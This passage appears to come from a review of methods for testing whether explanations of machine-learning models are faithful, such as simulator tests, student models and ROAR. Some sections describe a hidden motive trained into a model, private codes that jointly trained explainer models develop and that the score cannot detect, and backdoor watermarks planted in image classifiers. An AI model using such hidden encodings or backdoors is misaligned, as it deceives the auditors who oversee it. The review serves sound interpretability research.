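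Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 0" stops the simulator from solving the task directly, but it lets explanations leak information again. An "explanation" that revealed only that Class 0 means "surgeon" beat every real method. Poché and colleagues recommend including such a baseline and extra examples of the classifier's errors in every comparison.

The choice of simulator also matters. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained models to explain their own odd behaviour on open-ended prompts. The trained explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones, because they contained specific predictions that were often wrong.

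### Rebuilding a network's activity from text

A newer kind of explanation describes a network's internal state instead of one decision. As a language model processes text, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two modified copies of the model to turn these numbers into English. One copy, the verbalizer, writes a description of an activation. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The score measures how close the rebuilt activation is to the original, and the researchers train both copies together to raise it.

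The test needs no labels or human judges. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* repeated the method on a Qwen model and reached 70% variance explained, where 100% means perfect reconstruction. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions helped an auditor find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. The auditor found it 12 to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time without them.

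But the descriptions also contain false details, such as a quotation about a white jacket that wasn't in the text. Anthropic therefore reads them for recurring themes and tries to confirm findings by other methods. Some of these details may come from the first stage of training, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes. In that stage, both copies are trained on summaries of the preceding text, so the verbalizer learns to write like a summary even when the activation doesn't contain the details.

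### Why a false claim can go unnoticed

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) explains why the reconstruction score can't be trusted for individual claims. The score measures only whether the description contains enough information to rebuild the activation. If the reconstructor produces the same activation whether the description mentions a mirror or a compass, naming the wrong one doesn't lower the score.

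To find out which claims matter, Dingeto changed one claim at a time to a false alternative and measured the drop in the reconstruction score, which runs from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). A claim counts as grounded if the drop exceeds a threshold. On a publicly released verbalizer for Qwen-2.5-7B, descriptions scored 0.84, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded. The 2% is a lower bound, because the method missed most cases of a topic known to be in the activation.

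The high score seems to come from the general topic, since it was still 0.75 after paraphrasing but fell to 0.04 when Dingeto masked the content words. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the activations, were about a third as accurate at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general topic. Many of the details were apparently not in the activation.

Dingeto found a second failure in small models trained on invented stories, where every fact was known. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, but the description put her at a market with a mirror and still scored 0.94. Changing "market" or "mirror" lowered the score, so the reconstructor depended on the false words. It had learned what the verbalizer's wrong words stood for, much as a jointly trained predictor learns to read an encoding explanation.

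Such private codes developed in all five standard training runs. When the original reconstructor was replaced with one trained separately, without the verbalizer's outputs, the share of coded claims that were grounded fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims stayed grounded. Like EVAL-X, this test works because an evaluator that never trained with the explainer can't have learned its code.

### Training the explained model to be readable

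Rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims didn't help. It raised the reward but not the share of grounded claims in an independent check. Dingeto instead changes the explained model. The method, RECAP, adds simple linear predictors to one layer during training and makes them predict chosen facts about the text, such as which words have occurred. The training loss becomes

language-modelling loss + w × prediction loss,

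where w sets the weight of the second goal. The model then has to keep those facts in a form that a linear predictor can read.

On the story models, newly trained verbalizers stated the chosen facts correctly almost 100% of the time, and no codes appeared in five runs. The cost was 0.001 nats of language-modelling loss. On Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, the result was weaker:

| Measure on Pythia-160M | Without RECAP | With RECAP |
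|---|---|---|
| Stated words that were true | 6% | 44–46% |
| Chosen words present that the verbalizer stated | 7% | 29% |
| Probe ranks a true claim above a false one | 82% | 96% |
| The same, when an adversary picks the false word | 51% | 95% |

In the last row, the adversary replaces a true word with the false word that worsens the reconstruction score least. The penalty is about 87% smaller than for a random false word, so the reconstruction score is almost useless for detecting such edits. A new probe that reads the activation directly still detects them, but only in the model trained with RECAP.

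The guarantee covers only the chosen facts, and RECAP gave no advantage for words outside the chosen set. Most of the readability disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the extra predictors. RECAP also shows only what the activation stores, and changing the activation at that layer barely affected the model's behaviour. A more basic limit for someone judging explanations of an existing model is that RECAP produces a different model.

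In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) keep the explained model fixed and change the training goal. They found that ordinary reconstruction training makes descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also adds unsupported details. One limitation is that the reconstructor makes a single guess, which can hide differences between descriptions. If an activation were one number, "4 or 6, equally likely" and "usually 5, but 3 or 7 a quarter of the time" would both lead to a best guess of 5, with the same average squared error. Training on the whole range of activations that fit a description distinguishes the two. On three families of models, this kept the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth in unsupported details.

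## Student models that see explanations only in training

A simulator that reads the explanation at test time may simply find the answer in it. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by giving explanations to a student model only during training, while it learns to imitate the explained model, called the teacher. The student then has to predict the teacher's answers to new inputs.

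### Teaching with and without explanations

Pruthi and colleagues compare the student to someone applying to a university. The applicant can study past applications and their outcomes, and should predict future outcomes better if the committee also explained each decision. The automated version has four steps:

1. Run the teacher on a limited set of inputs and record its answers. The correct labels play no part.
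2. Compute an explanation for each answer.
3. Train one student on the inputs and answers alone, and another of the same design on the inputs, answers and explanations.
4. Give both students new inputs without explanations, and count how often each agrees with the teacher.

The score is the difference between the two rates of agreement:

gain = A(student taught with explanations) − A(student taught without),

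where A is the share of test inputs on which the student gives the teacher's answer. If the rates are 86% and 80%, the explanations are worth 6 points.

Hiding the teacher's answer in the explanation doesn't help a student that sees explanations only in training, because the student already has the answer then and gets no explanation during the test. To check this, Pruthi and colleagues built a "trivial" explainer for film reviews that highlights the first tenth of the words if the teacher's answer is positive and the next tenth if it is negative. A student trained on 1,000 reviews with these highlights agreed with the teacher on 82.8% of new reviews, compared with 91.5% for a student that had no explanations.

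An "explanation" that listed all the teacher's weights would still let a student copy the teacher exactly. The researchers therefore allow only explanations that people can read, such as highlighted words, and use some students whose architecture differs from the teacher's.

### Two ways to learn from highlighted words

The protocol doesn't specify how a student should use an explanation. Pruthi and colleagues tried two methods. Attention regularisation works on students with an attention mechanism, which gives each word a weight when the network combines information from the text. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

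loss = prediction loss + λ · D(e ‖ a).

Here a is the student's attention over the words, e is a distribution that puts nearly all its weight evenly on the highlighted words, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The number λ sets how strongly training pulls the student's attention towards the highlighted words.

In multitask learning, the student predicts both the teacher's answer y and the highlighted words e from the input x:

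loss = −log p(y | x) − log p(e | x).

The student uses the same underlying layers to predict the highlighted words and the answer, so learning to find those words can improve the features it uses for its answer. This also works for students without an attention mechanism.

The researchers first tried both methods on film reviews in which people had marked the passages that supported the label. With 600 reviews, attention regularisation raised accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5%, while multitask learning lowered it slightly, to 75.2%. Multitask learning began to help at 900 reviews. A tester who used only multitask learning on a small training set might therefore conclude that good explanations were useless.

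### Results for seven explainers

In the main experiment, the teacher was BERT-base, a pretrained language model that Pruthi and colleagues had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative, with 93.5% accuracy. Each explainer highlighted the top 10% of words in a review, so the explanations were similar in length. The table gives the percentage of new reviews on which the student agreed with the teacher. The column headings show the student, training method and number of training reviews. Layer conductance is related to integrated gradients but works on a layer inside the network.

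| Explanation | BERT-base, attention, 1,000 | BERT-base, multitask, 4,000 | LSTM with attention, attention, 1,000 | LSTM without attention, multitask, 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 93.6 | 78.2 | 71.1 |
| Random words | 90.6 | 94.1 | 78.2 | 75.8 |
| Trivial | 82.8 | 93.4 | 68.0 | 77.4 |
| LIME | 91.3 | 94.0 | 79.5 | 77.1 |
| Size of gradient | 91.6 | 94.3 | 79.0 | 77.3 |
| Layer conductance | 92.3 | 94.1 | 81.7 | 79.5 |
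| Integrated gradients | 92.6 | 94.5 | 80.8 | 78.8 |
| Teacher's attention | 93.9 | 96.0 | 81.1 | 78.1 |

The teacher's attention weights did best with the BERT students, and integrated gradients and layer conductance also did well overall. LIME was among the weakest, but it came first on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness in deletion tests without retraining. Pruthi and colleagues suggest this is because LIME fits its scores to texts with words missing, which resemble the inputs in those tests.

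The gain from explanations depends strongly on the number of training examples, because a student that sees enough of the teacher's answers can learn to predict the rest without explanations. On a question-answering task, explanations raised the student's score by 7.9 points with 250 examples and 2.9 points with 4,000, but gave no gain with 16,000. A gain is therefore hard to interpret without the number of examples, and an explainer that shows no gain may have been tested with too many examples for its explanations to help.

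### How stable the ranking is

Pruthi and colleagues used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse, to compare how explanation methods ranked across different students and training methods. The average τ was 0.52 over all combinations and 0.64 between the two training methods for the same student. These values support a coarse ranking, such as integrated gradients above LIME, but not an exact order.

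They also varied the size, learning rate and batch size of the LSTM with attention, and report an average τ of 0.95 across five settings, but the average ranks in their table give only about 0.7. Layer conductance came first in one setting and tied with LIME in another. Tuning evidently affects the rankings more than the reported τ indicates. They recommend averaging over varied students, training methods and numbers of examples.

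Explanations that help a student model may not help people. The researchers showed 30 crowdworkers 40 reviews with explanations and asked them to predict the teacher's answers on 20 reviews without explanations. The workers were right 75% of the time after seeing random highlights, 69% after attention and 68% after LIME, but the differences were not statistically significant. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) points to this mismatch and notes that the automated test was never meant to reproduce a study with people.

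### When any extra training target helps

Training on explanations can help a student regardless of what they contain, because the extra targets can act as a regulariser. A regulariser is anything in training that discourages a network from fitting accidental details of its examples. In the last column of the table, for the LSTM without attention, LIME's highlights added 6.0 points compared with no explanation, while random words added 4.7 and the trivial highlights 6.3. Pruthi and colleagues don't mark the gains from random or trivial highlights as statistically significant, but LIME's advantage over random words is only 1.3 points. A student trained on random highlights of the same length is therefore a safer baseline than one trained without explanations.

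Testers can shuffle the words of written explanations. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) did this in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* with three small language models trained on a larger model's reasoning. They placed the reasoning after the answer in the training texts, so at test time the student answered before writing any reasoning. Averaged over the three students and three multiple-choice datasets, accuracy was 64.9% when the students were trained without reasoning, 73.2% with it and 72.0% with its words shuffled. Shuffling kept about 86% of the gain, so the logic of the explanation can't have contributed much.

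The choice of words mattered, however. A few important words chosen with integrated gradients produced the full gain, while words chosen with Word2Vec, an older method for representing word meanings, produced none. This is evidence that the gain did not come from regularisation alone. The student seems to have learned which words connect a question to its answer.

Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization Through Reasoning*, found that the meaning of the explanations had a larger effect. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rate how natural a conversation sounds, using ratings and explanations combined from three other models. Averaged over seven test sets, the squared error was 0.0179 for a student trained on ratings alone and 0.0124 for one that also learned the explanations. When they replaced each explanation with random words drawn from all the explanations, in proportion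 to how common the words were, the error was 0.0160. So these random words gave about a third of the improvement that the real explanations did. Random dictionary words helped less, and on some test sets they didn't help at all.

Swapping explanations between inputs is a stricter control, because each explanation stays intact but is paired with the wrong input. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to find paths through mazes by first writing out the steps of a search algorithm. Models trained on steps from other mazes did about as well as models trained on the correct steps, and did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

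This doesn't hold for every task. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, swapped the worked solutions of arithmetic problems. A model trained on the swapped solutions still solved 82% of problems of the length it had trained on, compared with 100% for a model trained on the right solutions. On the longest problems, it solved 17% and the other model solved 58%. Always answering zero would have scored 15% on those problems. A tester who uses only easy inputs could wrongly conclude that the content of the solutions is irrelevant.

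The models in these four experiments learned from correct answers, combined ratings or a solver's steps, so none of the experiments measured how well a student imitates a particular teacher. The experiments show that the controls are feasible and can change the conclusion, but a tester still has to run those controls with the teacher's answers as the target.

### Learning the task instead of the teacher

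A teacher that is usually right is easy to imitate by being right. Suppose a teacher is correct on 93.5% of reviews, as BERT-base was, and the explanations make the student better at judging reviews, so that its own accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. Suppose also that its mistakes have nothing to do with the teacher's. With two classes, the two agree when both are right or both are wrong, so agreement rises from

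0.80 × 0.935 + 0.20 × 0.065 = 76.1%

to

0.90 × 0.935 + 0.10 × 0.065 = 84.8%.

The explanations would score 8.7 points, even though the student had learned nothing specific to this teacher. Highlights made by people can produce such a gain because they show which words matter for the task.

One control is to report agreement separately for inputs the teacher got wrong, where knowing the task doesn't help. For this reason, Pruthi and colleagues chose the reviews in their human study so that the teacher had misclassified half of them, but they report only overall agreement for student models.

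A second control is to train the student on explanations from another model that gave the same answers. If the gain stays the same, the explanations carried knowledge of the task. Mayne and colleagues made this swap with simulators that read the explanation at test time. For five families of language models, the simulators achieved 30 to 36% of the possible improvement with a model's own explanations and 28 to 33% with explanations from other families. The difference was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so about nine tenths of the benefit didn't depend on which model the explanation came from. The remaining tenth is statistically solid and bears most directly on faithfulness. No one seems to have run this control yet on students that see explanations only in training. It would be easy to add, since it needs only a second teacher and one more training run per student.

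### Explanations that suit the student

Attention weights may teach a student well because the student also uses attention. As Pruthi and colleagues reply, the teacher's attention also helped an LSTM student without attention, but it no longer led the other explanation methods. Attention beat integrated gradients by 1.3 points when the student was BERT-base, trained with attention regularisation on 1,000 reviews. With the LSTM student and 4,000 reviews, attention was 0.7 points behind integrated gradients and 1.4 behind layer conductance.

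*Learning to Scaffold* (Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) later used the same protocol on film reviews, but its students always produced attention-based explanations and had to match them to the teacher's. Compared with training without explanations, integrated gradients, one of the best explainers in the earlier study, raised agreement with the teacher from 81.7% to 83.0% with 500 reviews but lowered it from 83.4% to 81.8% with 1,000. It also lowered agreement on photographs and on a translation-rating task. The explainer and the kind of text were the same as in the earlier study, so the reversal probably comes from the different models and from the way the student used the explanation.

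Fernandes and colleagues also trained an explainer to raise the student's score. Their explainer is a weighted mixture of the teacher's attention heads, the separate attention mechanisms inside each layer. After each update of the student, they adjusted the weights so that the student would imitate the teacher better. With 500 reviews, agreement rose to 91.5%, compared with 83.0% for a plain average of the heads. This resembles the joint training that let L2X encode answers in its choice of features. The student can't read an answer here, because it gets no explanation at test time, but the explainer can still adapt to produce explanations that one kind of student learns from easily. Giving the finished explanations to new students of a different design would check for this. The main experiments don't test it, because they built the models for each task on a single pretrained network.

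Tuning can favour an explainer in the same way. Fernandes and colleagues set the weight of the explanation penalty to 5 for attention explainers and 0.2 for gradient-based ones, because smaller values worked better for gradients. A single value would have been unfair to gradients, but choosing values separately gives each explainer extra chances to score well by luck. A tester should allow the same number of trials for every explainer, including random highlights, and select the best trial for each using data excluded from the final score.

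### A student and a judge disagree

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026) applied both kinds of simulation test to the same written explanations. Three language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. Some of the explanations came from an attribution method, whose output the researchers put into words with fixed templates such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". An LLM rewrote others more fluently. The models wrote the rest themselves, either after answering or as step-by-step reasoning before answering.

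In the judge test, GPT-5-mini predicted a model's answer to a second question about the same passage, with and without the explanation of its first answer. In the student test, the researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B, to give the explained model's answers. All students had to write an answer and reasoning, but the training loss covered only the answer for the baseline student and also covered the explanation for the other student. Both then answered the second questions without seeing an explanation. The table gives the gains in exact matches, in percentage points, for two of the explained models.

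| Explanation | Llama-3-8B, judge | Llama-3-8B, student | Mistral-7B, judge | Mistral-7B, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template, sentence | 16.9 | −1.0 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Template, sentence and word | 8.9 | −1.0 | 8.1 | 0.1 |
| Template, word | −0.3 | −0.8 | −1.1 | 0.0 |
| Fluent rewrite | 1.7 | −0.7 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| Model's own, after answering | 3.2 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Model's own, step by step | 24.0 | 15.3 | 18.4 | 3.3 |

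With 1,204 questions, a gain of 0.1 points is one more correct answer. The templates therefore had no measurable benefit for the students, although the judge ranked the sentence template second among the explanations for both models. Step-by-step reasoning helped in both tests, but much more for Llama than for Mistral.

The paper also computed a rank correlation between judge and student gains for each type of explanation. It was strongly positive for step-by-step reasoning and weak or negative for templates. Recalculating it from the published gains gives about −0.3 for the sentence template. But each correlation uses only six pairs of numbers (three models and two ways of scoring), and most of the student gains for templates are close to zero, so the negative sign could easily be chance. Those near-zero gains are stronger evidence than the correlation that the judge and student results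 disagree.

The researchers attribute the disagreement to a difference between using an explanation on the spot and learning from it. A simpler cause may be that the judge's prompt included the questions and the model's first answer but not the passage, so a template that quoted a sentence gave the judge text it otherwise lacked. Even a randomly chosen sentence raised its exact matches for Llama by 4.5 points. The student already had the whole passage and gained nothing from the quotation. Showing the judge the passage in both conditions would test this.

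The student result for step-by-step reasoning can't come from an answer leaked at test time, but it may still reflect knowledge of the task. The researchers exchanged reasoning between the three models only in the judge test. There, another model's reasoning raised exact matches by 19.6 points on average, again about nine tenths of the 21.5-point gain from the model's own reasoning. They did not train students on exchanged or shuffled reasoning, so Llama's 15.3 points don't show how much the student learned about Llama in particular.

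## Checking the test with explanations of known quality

One way to check a faithfulness test is to run it on explanations whose relative quality is already clear. For example, if one heatmap is a damaged copy of another, the copy shouldn't score better. Song and colleagues tried this on ROAR in the 2026 version of their paper. They blurred heatmaps before ranking the pixels, and the blurred heatmaps nearly always scored better than the originals.

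### Blurring a map without looking at the model

The blur, a Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of one pixel, replaces each score with a weighted average of the scores around it. A second filter, max-pooling, gives each pixel the highest score in the 3 by 3 square around it. Neither filter uses the picture, the label or the network. Three image datasets, nine kinds of map and three removal levels (10, 30 and 50%) give 81 comparisons between filtered and plain maps for each filter. The table counts the comparisons in which filtering lowered the retrained network's accuracy, which is a better result on this test.

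| Test | Gaussian blur | Max-pooling |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 76 of 81 | 74 of 81 |
| ROAD (neighbour fill, with retraining) | 78 of 81 | 76 of 81 |

If the filters made no difference, about half of the comparisons would go each way. The neighbour fill did not help. The counts show only the direction of each difference, and some differences were small. The comparisons also share datasets and maps, so the 81 results are not independent. Even so, the pattern is too regular to be chance.

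The blurred maps can't have earned these scores by containing more information about the network. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Suppose someone receives a message about a secret and writes a summary of it, with no other access to the secret. The summary can't reveal more about the secret than the message did. Here the message is the heatmap and the secret is the model. Let A be the plain map, Ã the filtered map, X the picture, and Z whatever about the model and the explainer can affect the map. Then

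I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X).

The picture appears as a condition because a map depends on both the picture and the model, and only its dependence on the model matters here.

The inequality covers whole maps, but ROAR uses only the top-ranked pixels. A plain gradient map is noisy, and averaging neighbouring scores may cancel some of the noise. The top tenth of the blurred map could therefore describe the model better than the top tenth of the plain map, even though the blurred map contains less information overall. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't rank the two sets of altered images. A better score after blurring doesn't prove that the test is wrong, but it does show that a map can score better on ROAR without containing more information about the model.

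### Two features and a map that ignores the model

Song and colleagues also construct a case in which the test is clearly wrong. An input has two features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability and independent of the other. The label is the first feature. Some models rely on feature 1 and others on feature 2, and the explainer correctly reports which, with the map (2, 1) for models that rely on feature 1 and (1, 2) for models that rely on feature 2. The tester removes the top-ranked half of the input, which is one feature.

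The processing step adds the two scores, which always gives 3, and outputs (3, 3 − ε), where ε is a small positive number. The processed map is the same for every model, so it contains no information about any of them. It always ranks feature 1 first.

| Model relies on | Plain map removes | Accuracy after retraining | Processed map removes | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | Feature 1 | 50% | Feature 1 | 50% |
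| Feature 2 | Feature 2 | 100% | Feature 1 | 50% |

If the two kinds of model are equally common, accuracy after retraining averages 75% with the plain map and 50%, the best possible score, with the processed map. A model that relies on feature 2 is useless for this task, but an explanation that shows this reliance is still faithful. ROAR gives that explanation a worse score because the retrained model can use feature 1.

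The example works only because ε is subtracted from the second score. Subtracting it from the first would make the processed map always remove feature 2, which leaves accuracy at 100% and gives the worst possible score. So the proof shows only that this failure can happen. The experiments with blurring suggest that it is common for photographs, because blurring suits how photographs store information.

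### Scattered pixels and solid blocks

Random masks show this most clearly. Song and colleagues compared removing scattered pixels from bird photographs with removing a single rectangle, at several removal levels, including half the image. The table shows accuracy (%) after retraining on these photographs, which come from CUB-200, a collection covering 200 species.

| Share of the picture removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
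|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56 | 65.86 |
| 30% | 72.69 | 43.84 |
| 70% | 67.72 | 17.05 |
| 90% | 61.95 | 5.33 |

Removing a rectangle covering 10% of the image reduced accuracy more than removing 70% of the image in scattered pieces. With 90% removed, two equally uninformative "explanations" differed by almost 57 points. Few explainers in a published comparison differ by that much.

Real explainers produce masks between these extremes. Song and colleagues measured smoothness by total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring values. In a yes-or-no mask, this is the number of places where a removed pixel touches one that stays. A solid square of 100 pixels has 40 such places, while 100 isolated pixels have 400. Smoother maps scored better, and total variation accounted for 82% to 95% of the differences in retrained accuracy across the unfiltered maps, depending on the dataset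 and removal level.

This correlation alone could mean that smoother explainers are more faithful, and each figure is based on only a few kinds of map. The random rectangles and the filters change smoothness without using the model, which makes that interpretation much less plausible. GradCAM was an exception, with no clear gain or loss from filtering. Its maps are already coarse, so a small filter hardly changes them.

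Song and colleagues recommend reporting total variation next to the ROAR score. Readers would then know about the bias, but not how much of a particular score comes from smoothness. A random control with the same mask shapes as the explainer measures that more directly.

### Does a block deserve its good score?

A defender of ROAR can reply that the rectangle scored well because it removed more information about the bird's species, and that the retrained network's accuracy correctly reflects this loss. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are nearly identical, so deleting scattered pixels usually leaves a near-copy next to each hole, while deleting a rectangle removes the near-copies too.

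This reply works if the question is about the data. Someone who wants to know which part of a scan contains the signs of a disease has good reason to prefer a region to scattered pixels, and may not care which network produced the map. A solid region also comes closer to covering everything relevant to the task, which Cai and colleagues interpret as ROAR's requirement. But an explainer should still get credit only for where it puts the region, because a randomly placed rectangle also benefits from its shape.

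The reply fails if the question is about the explained model. Suppose a network classifies birds by a few pixels at the tip of the beak. A faithful map marks those pixels, but removing them will barely lower the accuracy of a retrained network. Marking the whole head would improve the score but make the explanation less accurate.

Park and colleagues, who proposed GOAR, object more generally that the result of removing pixels depends on the choice of coordinates. If two pictures from different classes differ by the same amount in three pixels, ROAR has to remove all three before a network can no longer tell the pictures apart. If the same pictures are described in rotated coordinates, with the first axis pointing along the difference between them, removing one coordinate is enough, although neither the pictures nor the explanation has changed. GOAR avoids this problem by subtracting the heatmap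 from the picture in growing amounts, which removes a pattern instead of individual pixels. Park and colleagues concede that removing pixels is acceptable when the goal is to rank pixels. Most testers want such a ranking from a heatmap, so the objection matters mainly for explanations meant to identify a direction or pattern in the data.

### Ladders of degraded explanations

A tester can also damage an explanation step by step and check whether the test ranks the versions from least to most damaged. Zheng and colleagues did this by adding noise, and ROAR ranked one series of versions in almost exactly the reverse order. ROAR's bias toward smooth maps can't easily explain that reversal, because the noise presumably made the maps rougher. A retraining test can evidently have several biases that affect its rankings in different ways.

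Park and colleagues created explanations of known quality for artificial data with 64 features, where one class has an average of 1 in every feature and the other an average of −1. The correct explanation gives every feature the same weight, and they mixed it with increasing amounts of noise to make worse ones. ROAR and ROAD, both with retraining, gave every mixture the same score, but GOAR distinguished the mixtures. The ROAR and ROAD scores didn't vary because any single feature is enough to classify about 97% of these examples correctly, so it makes no difference which features the tester removes until nearly all of them are gone.

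Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, applied a ladder to tests that don't retrain. They also proposed a test that rebuilds the model's predictions from the explanation. For example, if the average prediction is a 30% risk of illness, and in the explanation being 60 adds 10 points and the patient's blood pressure subtracts 4, the rebuilt prediction is 36%. The score is R², the share of the variation in the model's output that the rebuilt predictions reproduce on new data. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0.

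This predictor has nothing to fit except the overall average. The researchers see this as an advantage over student models, since a capable student can learn from the data what the explanation left out.

The experiments used 13 real tabular datasets, on subjects from concrete strength to spam, and nine artificial ones. The explained models were random forests, gradient-boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines. The four explainers were SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots and accumulated local effects. The last two produce a curve for each feature. A partial dependence plot shows the model's average prediction when every row gets the same value of that feature, while accumulated local effects add up small local changes in the prediction.

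The ladder started with the intact curves. The next three rungs added noise of 0.5, 1 and 2 times each curve's spread. The last rung shuffled each curve's values, so the effects kept their sizes but belonged to the wrong feature values. The table shows how often each test ranked the intact explanation above a damaged one on the real data, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Test | What it measures | Noise 0.5 | Noise 2 | Shuffled |
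|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Whether larger scores go with larger changes in output when features are reset | 94% | 99% | 100% |
| Rebuilt predictions | Accuracy of predictions made from the explanation | 93% | 98% | 99% |
| Max-sensitivity | How little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Infidelity | Error in predicting the effect of small random changes | 76% | 96% | 35% |
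| Sparseness | Whether a few features get most of the score | 37% | 36% | 29% |
| Complexity | How thinly the score is spread (less is better) | 34% | 34% | 28% |

Of the five established tests, faithfulness correlation and max-sensitivity ranked the explanations in the correct order. Infidelity handled noise adequately but usually rated the shuffled explanation better than the intact one. Selbæk and Hammer think this is because it depends mostly on the size of the feature scores, which shuffling preserves. Sparseness and complexity reversed the correct order at every level. Noise tends to inflate the score of some feature at random, which makes the explanation look more concentrated and so improves both measures. Selbæk and Hammer's own test did about as well as faithfulness correlation.

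A test can pass a ladder without measuring faithfulness, as max-sensitivity did. Max-sensitivity measures stability, so an explanation that is the same for every input would get a perfect score whatever the model did. It probably passed because noise makes curves jagged, and jagged curves change quickly. Passing a ladder only shows that a test detects the kind of damage used to build that ladder. Selbæk and Hammer also warn that another kind of damage might produce a different order, because their ladder damages curves and three of the six tests use scores derived from those curves.

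Their own test also needed a control, so they replaced the explanation with simple averages of the model's output for each range of a feature's values, then fitted a weight to every curve. The control scored 0.781. With fitted weights, SHAP scored 0.823, accumulated local effects 0.806, partial dependence 0.805 and LIME 0.762. LIME therefore scored below the control, although they conclude that every explanation method beat it. Most of the score can be reached without an explanation, so only the small difference above 0.781 is evidence for an explanation method.

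One tempting version of the test uses a predictor that interpolates between the sums of each row's SHAP scores. This ignores the explanation completely, because the scores for a row always add up to the model's output minus its average, so the predictor is only interpolating between the model's outputs. Made-up scores with the same sums would do exactly as well. A tester could discover this by first trying scores shuffled within each row, which leaves the sums unchanged.

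A series of progressively worse explanations for checking ROAR should keep the same mask shapes throughout, since adding noise changes smoothness as well as quality. One way is to swap maps between pictures, first for 20% of the pictures, then 40%, and so on up to 100%. Each step has the same collection of shapes, but more of the maps belong to the wrong picture. In a removal test without leakage, accuracy should rise with each step. If it falls, leakage is a likely cause, because swapping also breaks the link between the mask and the class.

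### Planting the answer

Another approach is to train a model so that the tester already knows what its answers are based on. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) use a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a model give an answer chosen by an attacker. They stamp a faint watermark on some of the training pictures and change the labels of those pictures to, for example, "frog". The trained model then classifies ordinary pictures normally but labels almost any picture with the watermark "frog".

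To test an explainer, they give the model a watermarked picture of a horse, ask the explainer for a map of the evidence for "frog", and replace the top-ranked pixels with pixels from the clean picture. If the map found the watermark, this removes it, and the model should answer "horse" again. They record how often the model still answers "frog" and how much of the watermark the map found. They use a third score to check that the evidence for "horse" recovers and the evidence for "frog" falls, which guards against explainers that only find pixels whose replacement disrupts the "frog" answer.

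The model stays the same throughout, and the repaired picture lies between two pictures it can already handle, so distribution shift should be small. Yang and colleagues reject retraining for this purpose because it changes the model under test. Given a perfect map, ROAR would grey out the watermark in exactly the pictures labelled "frog", so the new network could learn the grey patch as a new trigger for "frog". Restoring the original clean pixels leaves no such patch, but this is possible only with planted features, because otherwise no clean copy exists.

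They tested nine explainers on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of traffic signs. Explainers based on gradients, or on gradients added up along a path, generally beat those with coarse maps, such as GradCAM. The path-based ones did best on traffic signs and the plain gradient-based ones on CIFAR-10. This ranking is nearly the opposite of ROAR's, which favored smooth maps. But a coarse map can't follow the fine lines of a watermark, and it might have done better with a larger planted object. The choice of planted feature can therefore affect which explainer does best.

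### Do results on planted features carry over?

Planting a feature doesn't guarantee that the model uses it. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) points out that a feature that looks easy to people may not be easy for a network, which may do well by using something else. The paper therefore changes the labels as well as the pictures, so that nothing outside the planted region can account for the model's accuracy. For example, if the tester assigns labels by coin flip and adds a mark that matches the label 95% of the time, a model that is right on 95% of new pictures must be using the mark, because without it the model would be right on only 50%.

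Even when a model uses the planted feature, the explainer may highlight it for another reason. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in three settings. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it was a useful clue. In the second, half of each class had the watermark, so it was useless. In the third, the training pictures had no watermark. They computed maps for the same test pictures with and without the watermark.

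The first network clearly relied on the watermark. Its score for separating the classes (100 is perfect, 50 is guessing) fell from 92 on pictures like those in its training set to 79 when the watermark no longer matched the class. The second network scored 89 in both cases. Yet all five explainers strongly highlighted the watermark for every network, including the one that had never seen it in training. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the explainers assigned to that area, while the watermark's usefulness as a clue in training explained at most 3%. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge filter.

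Some of this attribution may be legitimate. A network trained with a useless watermark may have to detect it to ignore it, and its output can still respond to those pixels. Yang and colleagues also found that more visible triggers were no easier for explainers to locate, which suggests that visibility alone doesn't explain the attribution. But an explainer that highlights a watermark about equally for a network that relies on it and one that doesn't is of little use for telling the two apart. In the horse photographs, the heatmap alone was therefore weak evidence that the classifier relied on the source tag, whereas cutting the tag out and pasting it onto an image of a car gave strong evidence.

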